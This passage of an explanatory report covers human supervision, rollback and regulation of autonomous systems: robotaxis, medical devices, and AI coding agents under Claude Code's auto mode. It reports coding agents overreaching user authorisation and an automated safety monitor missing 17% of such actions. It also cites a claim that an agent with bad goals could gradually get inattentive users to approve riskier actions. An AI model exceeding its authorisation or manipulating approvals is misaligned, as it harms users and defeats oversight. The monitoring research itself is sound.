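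The undo period has to be longer than the time people take to find mistakes. A company that keeps backups for 30 days but checks its accounts every three months can undo only about a third of the errors it finds. Keeping the backups longer or checking more often would be better evidence for a step up in autonomy than just having an undo button.

Waiting also makes undoing an error riskier, because other people keep working. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the old file removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both had changed the same line, the software had to leave the decision to a person.

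A test with version control went worse. The agent saved a change, then a colleague saved another. A command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed the colleague's from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place.

### Stopping halfway through a task

A surgical robot can acceptably stop halfway through milling a bone because a surgeon is in the room and can finish the operation. An agent that stops while moving 1,000 customer records between two systems may leave 600 in one and 400 in the other, with nobody watching. Claude Code's auto mode normally hands over to the user after it has blocked too many actions. In runs with no user to ask, it ends the process, which prevents further damage but doesn't fix work left half done.

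Starting again after a failure can repeat actions that already succeeded. If the connection fails just after an agent orders a payment, the agent may be unable to determine whether the payment went through, and retrying could pay the bill twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the step never ran, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. Banks can discard duplicates by giving each payment a unique number. Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint creates the same problem, because the agent may repeat everything it has done since, including the payment.

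Database engineers use an older method for long tasks, called a saga. Each step has a compensating step, and if the task fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the work already done. Some agent systems now copy this method. It works only if every compensating step exists and succeeds, and some effects can't be undone. For example, a message cancelling a meeting doesn't help someone who has already boarded a train to get there. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes that before a user rolls back a task, the software should show which steps it can undo and which it can't.

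Such recovery tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, found that these agents increasingly detect errors but much less often undo the consequences. A company can reduce the problem by dividing a task into self-contained parts. For example, an agent that finishes moving one customer's records before starting on the next can stop after any customer without leaving any records half moved.

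## Whether a supervising person makes autonomy safer

When a company can't undo a system's mistakes or be sure of stopping it safely, the usual safeguard is a human supervisor. California requires one in the first phase of testing driverless cars, and Utah requires one at the start of its prescribing pilots. A supervisor helps only by catching errors before they do harm, but people are much worse at this than the arrangement assumes.

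### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After a long spell of watching a computer do this, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. They may then be unable to tell whether a fault in the process or their own overcorrection is causing the swings. People usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than normal, even though lack of practice has left them with less.

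Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before learning it.

Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

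Bainbridge's last objection is that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. She called this kind of supervision an "impossible task". That description fits a fast controller that balances dozens of variables, but it is too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. For example, a clerk can see that a letter has the wrong name on it without being able to write the software that produced it.

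Her paper is mostly reasoning from earlier studies, with few new measurements. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later looked for the same problems in three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Why better machines get worse supervision

Psychologists use the term "complacency" for checking an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

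Supervisors have some reason to check less carefully as a machine improves. If it is right 9,999 times in 10,000, almost every check is wasted effort, and a busy person has other things to do. But the supervisor then catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose software gets 2% of cases wrong and its supervisor catches half of the errors, so 1% of cases end up wrong. The maker then halves the software's error rate to 1%, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only a tenth of the errors, so 0.9% of cases end up wrong. Halving the software's error rate has reduced the final error rate by only a tenth.

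A company in this position may conclude that its supervisor is as useful as ever, because few errors get past the pair. It would have to measure the supervisor separately to find out that she has almost stopped contributing.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

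| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises the emergency, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
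| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. At the speed limit, the car would cover a third of a mile in that time.

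The operator had completed a three-week training course, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had recently won an award for her performance. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, the company had also removed the second operator, who used to record notable events. The remaining operator then had to record them too, on a tablet.

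The engineers had designed the car to rely on the operator. They switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Their own software delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable after that delay, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe.

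Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test gave similar results. In this situation, the supervised test car was probably more dangerous than the ordinary Volvo it was built from, because its designers relied on the supervisor instead of automatic protection.

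The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The crash is imperfect evidence for Bainbridge's argument, because the operator chose to watch television and her half-hour limit applies to people who are trying to pay attention. But the NTSB also concluded from wider research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which makes it hard to blame the crash mostly on one operator.

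When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on.

### How long drivers take to take over

The driver of a level 3 car can look away until the car requests a takeover, so they no longer have to watch constantly, but they do need enough warning. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them done in simulators. Takeover time is measured from the request, or from the event that calls for a response, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

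*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average, with averages for individual tests ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, the averages were between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably already watching the road.

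Average times are a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long upper tail, about 8% would need more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10. These drivers faced no immediate danger, and some would have moved faster if they had.

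Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly when they held a device or did something that needed their eyes. They took over faster in urgent situations, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. Earlier reviews had judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds of warning and that 10 seconds seems adequate. A longer warning is not always better, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

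These figures measure how soon drivers responded. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the analysis did not measure how good the responses were. A driver who swerves into the next lane after two seconds would have a good takeover time even if the swerve was dangerous.

At 67 mph, a car travels about 300 metres in 10 seconds, so to give a person 10 seconds' warning, it has to detect 300 metres in advance that it will need help. It can do this at the end of a motorway or when a lane closure is on the map. The Uber car detected its emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for any takeover request to give a distracted person enough time. A person on standby therefore protects against problems that the car can predict, and much less against its mistakes about what is in front of it.

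### What Claude Code users approve

Coding agents usually ask for permission before acting, which gives the person unlimited time to decide. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. A newer figure is 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Two other results from Anthropic are better evidence of how carefully people review. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their time, although many of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger. Paid testers in the experiment stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

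As users gain experience, many stop approving individual actions. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's February 2026 study that new users let the agent run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with roughly 750 sessions of experience. The more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.

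*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* favours the interpretation that experienced users have changed how they supervise. On this reading, they let the agent work and step in when needed instead of reviewing each action, and the extra interruptions are a sign that they are watching. The alternative, which complacency research would predict, is that people get used to an agent that is nearly always right and stop checking it.

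The interruption figures support this less strongly than they seem to. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, whereas someone who auto-approves can only interrupt, so part of the rise would come from the change of setting even if people paid no more attention than before. Many interruptions may also be unrelated to safety, such as when a user remembers a missing instruction. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, so some of the move to auto-approve may be people adjusting the product to suit them. Long-term users may also have been more trusting from the start, which a comparison between groups can't rule out.

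To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and see which actions they interrupt. Users who are monitoring should interrupt risky actions more often than safe ones, and before they cause damage, while users who have stopped paying attention would mostly interrupt after noticing a bad result. Researchers could also insert a fake dangerous action into auto-approved work and record how many users stop it and how quickly. Anthropic's testers were approving prompts, so their results don't settle how well people monitor.

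Even if the favourable reading is right, monitoring can't do everything approval could. An agent can delete a shared branch in less than a second, before even a user who is watching closely can stop it, so fast, irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Replacing the approver with software

By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In auto mode, an automated reviewer does the checking that users had often already stopped doing. Anthropic tested the reviewer on real actions by agents working for its own employees.

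| Test | Actions | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |

An overreaching action is one that goes further than the user authorised, such as deleting something that the agent assumed was in the way. The reviewer missed about 9 of the 52. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

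(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of actions, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52, the interval is 9.4% to 29.7%. If a company's agents attempted 100 such actions a month, about 9 to 30 would get through on average, a wide range for anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Engineers also used these cases to tune the reviewer, which probably makes the result look a little better than it would on new cases.

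A fast first check alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions, which is defensible if users would otherwise turn the checks off.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer for the coding tool Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The paper doesn't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses, so these numbers don't establish how much safety it provides.

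The automated reviewer did far better than the paid testers. According to Anthropic's counts, the reviewer missed 116 commands and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, given their overall catch rate of 13.6%. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the software. Ghanem makes the general point that a second reviewer adds less than its own catch rate suggests if it misses the same cases as the first.

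Evidence from actual use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so some may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

None of these comparisons involved a careful expert who reads every command. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for one and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The design also brings back one of Bainbridge's problems, because the session returns to manual approval when the automated reviewer has blocked too many actions. The user then has to take over while the agent keeps attempting things that look dangerous, after perhaps an hour of not following what it did.

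### When a supervisor counts

A company that wants to count a supervisor as a safeguard should first show that even a slow, distracted person would have time to react after the first sign of failure they could notice. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build a plant if engineers couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

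The supervisor also needs information that doesn't depend entirely on the system being right. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. According to lecture slides from NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and showing people what the automation is doing reduces those problems. But according to Ghanem, a person who sees the machine's conclusion before forming a view is no longer an independent check. In the imaginary hospital, the radiologist should look at the scan before the software's suggestion appears.

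Operators need regular practice to stay competent. Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the fewest chances to learn on the job. Any estimate of what the automation saves should include the cost of that training.

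Authority means that the supervisor can stop the system at once, without asking a manager or being punished for a false alarm, and that the system can't switch off the supervision. The workload also has to be manageable. Someone who approves a handful of consequential actions a day may read each one, but can't be expected to read the fiftieth routine prompt of the afternoon as carefully. Long stretches with nothing happening are just as bad, and the supervisor then needs breaks or a second person to help.

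Meeting these conditions makes good supervision possible, but the company still has to measure how many errors the supervisor catches. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text of a request, so nothing dangerous could run. The hospital could similarly add scans with known cancers to the radiologist's queue without telling her which ones they are. If she caught all of the first 20, the hospital could be 95% confident that she catches at least 86% of cancers like those.

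## Incident reports, software changes and the withdrawal of permission

A supervisor deals with individual errors, but somebody also has to decide whether the system should keep its permission. Under California DMV rules, a permit to deploy driverless cars stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Meanwhile, the software changes, the fleet grows and the tests behind the original decision get older. Unless the regulator hears about failures and changes, it cannot know whether the permit is still justified.

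### Which crashes a company must report

In 2021, NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to the carmakers, software developers and fleet operators it names.

A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without the 30-second window, a crash would not be reportable if the system handed control to the driver just before impact. The reporting deadline depends on the harm caused and the kind of system.

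| What happened | Automated driving, levels 3 to 5 | Driver assistance, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

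The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news story or lawsuit that it hasn't verified. Companies must also report crashes that their car contributed to without touching anything. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its own safety comparison. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The previous version gave companies one day to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet that deadline, while the agency's follow-up often started several days later. A five-day deadline is still much faster than reporting under the older defect-reporting system, in which manufacturers report quarterly, and only when somebody blames a defect.

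### How medical device reporting differs

US manufacturers of medical devices have more time but must report more kinds of event. They have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and five working days if they must act to prevent a wider danger. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

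The federal crash order has no equivalent of the malfunction rule. If a robotaxi drives into a lane full of road workers and hits nothing, its operator has no crash to report. California covers some of these cases. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must then inform the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the case as dangerous. The DMV can also demand information about an incident it learns of from the public or an online video.

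### When reports yield a failure rate

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on more than safety:

reports = failures per mile × miles driven × share of failures reported

Suppose three companies each file 20 crash reports in a year.

| | Miles driven | Share of crashes reported | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 million | 100% | 2 |
| Company B | 40 million | 100% | 0.5 |
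| Company C | 10 million | 25% | 8 |

Company C is 16 times as dangerous as company B, but a regulator who sees only the reports can't tell them apart. Compulsory reporting should bring the share of incidents reported close to 100%, and with mileage data the regulator can then calculate the incident rate. With voluntary reports and no mileage, a fall from 20 reports to 10 might mean that the cars improved, that they drove less, or that staff stopped filling in the form.

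Crash counts can be incomplete even when the law requires reporting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers may never hear about some crashes of privately owned level 2 cars. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it knows about more of them. Robotaxi companies monitor their own fleets and should miss very few crashes. However, the federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so its counts can't be used to compare crash rates. California now collects mileage every quarter.

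Medical device reports have the same limitation, and the FDA warns against calculating rates from them. The 72,000 reports of AED failures helped justify a stricter approval route, but they don't show how likely an AED is to fail when somebody needs it.

### Seven changes that need a new decision

Even an accurate failure rate applies only to particular software in a particular setting. California lists seven changes that a company can't make until the DMV approves an amended application.

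| Change | Why the old record may not apply |
|---|---|
| A different SAE level | A person on standby may have prevented some crashes |
| A new type of road | Freeways are faster and have fewer safe places to stop |
| A top speed more than 15 mph higher | The car needs more distance to stop |
| A new area | Junctions, weather and local driving habits differ |
| Removing a restriction, such as one on fog | The car has little or no record in those conditions |
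| A new make or model | Brakes and sensor positions differ |
| Different days or hours | Traffic and light differ |

The company must submit an updated safety case and drive 25,000 test miles across its intended operating limits, or 250,000 for heavy goods vehicles. It doesn't have to repeat the full mileage stages for its first permit. By the zero-failure formula, 25,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 8,300 miles. The requirement is also the same whether the company wants to add Sunday mornings or freeways, so the company has to explain in its safety case how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Covington notes that companies may need to allow extra time for this.

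A new release of the driving software is not on the list of seven changes. A company could rewrite much of its system and keep its permit, as long as the rewrite doesn't involve any of those changes or add functions the company never disclosed. The DMV mostly relies on the company's own process for approving releases, but it can ask which software version a car was running during an incident, which helps it connect a new problem to an update.

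### Updates approved before they exist

For medical software that uses AI, the FDA instead lets a manufacturer include a plan for future updates in its original application (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan may still need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

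The maker of the imaginary scan software might plan to retrain it for a third model of scanner. The maker could promise to test each new version on 200 scans with known cancers and release only versions that detect the cancer in at least 180. It should also repeat the tests on the two original scanners, because retraining can make software worse at tasks it used to do well. The plan would not cover detecting a second disease.

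Passing such a test is weaker evidence if the company tries many versions. Software that finds only 87% of cancers has a 12% chance of passing. If the company tests five such versions, each on fresh scans, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes. If the plan lets each version be one percentage point worse than the last, quality could also drop ten points over ten updates. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this.

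California mostly accepts old evidence when the software changes but asks for more when the setting changes. Under an FDA plan, the old evidence continues to support the device as long as each new version passes the agreed tests. A robotaxi regulator could combine the two approaches, using agreed tests for new software and making a new decision for new roads.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars injured a pedestrian. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped.

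The car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Luu, who published notes on a law firm's 200-page investigation for Cruise, reports that the software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet. The car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the system treated the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor failure. She survived with serious injuries.

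In most crashes, pulling over protects people from the traffic behind. This time, staying still would have been safer.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. They planned to show officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The table gives Cruise's account of that day's briefings, as the investigation recorded it.

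| Time on 3 October | Audience | What Cruise showed | Did Cruise raise the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, which froze or went black at key points | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| 12:30 p.m. | State utilities commission, by phone | Nothing; Cruise staff say the commission declined the video | No |
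| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times, without problems | No, but officials saw it and asked |

The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise disclosed no further movement. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise had uploaded the full video to NHTSA on the afternoon after the crash, but it left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports. Nobody had told the paralegal who filed the ten-day report to include it. Cruise added the dragging in its 30-day report, on 2 November. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for a crash another driver had started. When engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive and chief operating officer said no.

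On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to a DMV statement quoted by The Blaze. Cruise then paused its driverless rides in every market, as Michigan Public (2024) reported, and on 2 November it recalled 950 of its driving systems. The chief executive resigned. By then, Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019, according to Fortune (2023).

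In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### A dangerous car and an unreliable witness

The DMV gave two separate grounds for the suspension: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

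The crash record alone could not have established the first ground, because one injured pedestrian in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. But the crash revealed a fault that could recur whenever someone was trapped under a Cruise car. Engineers can correct such a fault in software, and a regulator can ask for tests showing that the car now stays still.

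The second failure is harder to repair because a software update doesn't restore a regulator's trust in the company. Crash reports, mileage and the description of the safety case all come from the company, so a regulator that can't trust one of them has reason to doubt the rest.

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, put most of the blame for the suspension on disclosure. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's criticism of Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. The report therefore can't show whether the DMV would have suspended an open and honest company for the same crash.

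The firm also concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video each time. That makes a plan to hide the footage less likely, but it's a poor excuse, because when the video froze, Cruise's staff could have told officials in one sentence what it showed. Luu thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If so, regulators should expect the same problem from other companies.

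The case also weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for relaxing its deadline, which was that most companies contact the agency promptly after a notable crash. Cruise emailed NHTSA within ten hours and briefed it that morning, but the briefing left out the dragging.

### Taking back part of a permit

California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's operations without suspending its whole permit. The DMV can limit fleet size, location, speed, operating hours and the weather in which the cars drive, or require a test driver to return to the car. It can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

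The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active freeway construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The freeway ban covers deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED reports in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

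Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, which limited its service to city streets. It had offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo's record of 271.3 million miles was weak evidence in its defence, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes.

A restriction has to match the fault. A freeway ban would not have prevented Cruise's pullover, which could happen on any street. Halving the fleet would have halved the exposure but left each trip as dangerous as before. Requiring a driver in every car would have addressed the fault more directly, because the driver could have kept the car from moving. None of these measures would have made Cruise's reports more trustworthy.

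### What it takes to step a system down

The cost of a slow response is easy to estimate:

extra failures = increase in failures per mile × miles per day × days until someone acts

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis drives 150,000 miles a day, and a faulty update adds one injury crash per million miles. The update would cause about 3.3 extra injury crashes if regulators acted after 22 days, as the DMV did with Cruise, and 0.75 if they acted after five.

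But injury crashes are too rare to reveal the fault that quickly. At 0.7 per million miles, close to Waymo's rate, the fleet would normally have about three a month. An alarm set at seven crashes a month would go off by chance in about 4% of normal months. If an update doubled the crash rate, the alarm would miss it in the first month more than half the time. More frequent events, such as cars getting stuck in traffic lanes, would reveal some faults sooner, but California collects reports of them from deployed fleets only every quarter. A regulator that wants an early warning therefore depends on police notices, complaints and whatever the company volunteers.

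The regulator also needs the authority to act before it can prove that the failure rate has risen. California has that authority for now. Sidley notes that a bill before Congress in spring 2026 would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case. The bill's effect on existing permits is uncertain, but it could leave a state with much less power to act on the data it has, even if those data are good.

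Finally, the service has to be able to run at a lower level. Waymo's cars can take city streets instead of freeways, which makes some trips slower. Putting a driver back is harder if the company no longer employs any, and impossible in a car built without a steering wheel or pedals. The imaginary hospital would have a similar problem if it let its software send letters alone and then lost its radiologists. If it later discovered a fault, it might have nobody to approve the letters, and would have to either keep using the faulty software or stop checking scans.

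## Autonomy levels and evidence requirements proposed for AI agents

A company needs a permit to run robotaxis in California, but it can usually let an AI agent update its customer database without outside approval. It chooses the agent's autonomy level and decides for itself whether the evidence supports that level. Researchers have published several scales for grading agents' autonomy. Proposals for what evidence a company should have before giving an agent more autonomy are newer, and companies have tried very few of them.

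### One research task at five levels

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. Their running example is a request for help with the economic impact of generative AI, and at every level the same agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. The last column of the table shows what happens at each level when the agent encounters an article behind a paywall.

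| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does | The paywalled article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, completes code | Plans and runs the project | The user runs into it and deals with it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, forms hypotheses, analyses the data; can take over at any time | The agent reports it, and the user says to skip it |
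| 3 | Consultant | Does nearly all the work and checks its direction and sources with the user | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes; may be unable to take over | The agent asks for a login |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the sources, data and methods | Supplies passwords and confirms the report's format | The agent asks for a password, and ignores the article if it can't get in |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report | Reads the activity log; can only shut the agent down | The agent finds another way or does without |

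A level 1 agent only makes recommendations, and from level 2 it carries out part of the work. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in the questions the agent asks the user. When writing a report, for example, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent decides on a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. Users can easily click "yes" to such a request without thinking. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and add that an agent with bad goals could gradually get an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

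Level 5 requires that the user have no way to redirect the agent. If someone turns on full auto-approve in Claude Code and leaves it unattended, the agent is still below level 5, because the user could have interrupted it and given new instructions. Like SAE's driving levels, the scale is based on the system's design, not on how attentive the person is.

Feng and colleagues doubt that level 5 is worth the risk in most cases, because small errors build up when nobody corrects them. They make an exception for agents in a closed environment, and for material so complex that a user would add more errors than they removed.

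The "user" may also be another AI agent. If one agent calls a second and approves its actions, the second can be at level 4 with no human involved. Anyone relying on these levels for human oversight would need to check whether the user is human.

### Scales that grade something else

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Higher levels become possible as systems become more capable. Morris and colleagues also say that the right level for a task may be lower than the highest one a system could manage, which narrows their disagreement with Feng and colleagues.

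The two scales use some of the same words differently. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant that helps only when called on, while in Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the AI does most of the work. A manager who approves "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore be approving either arrangement.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels into six grades of autonomy, from none to full. They grade an agent separately on how much it can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can handle. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar separation for AI that does research, and adds reliability and risk to the properties to report alongside autonomy.

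Names matter here because users are often unsure what an agent requires of them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

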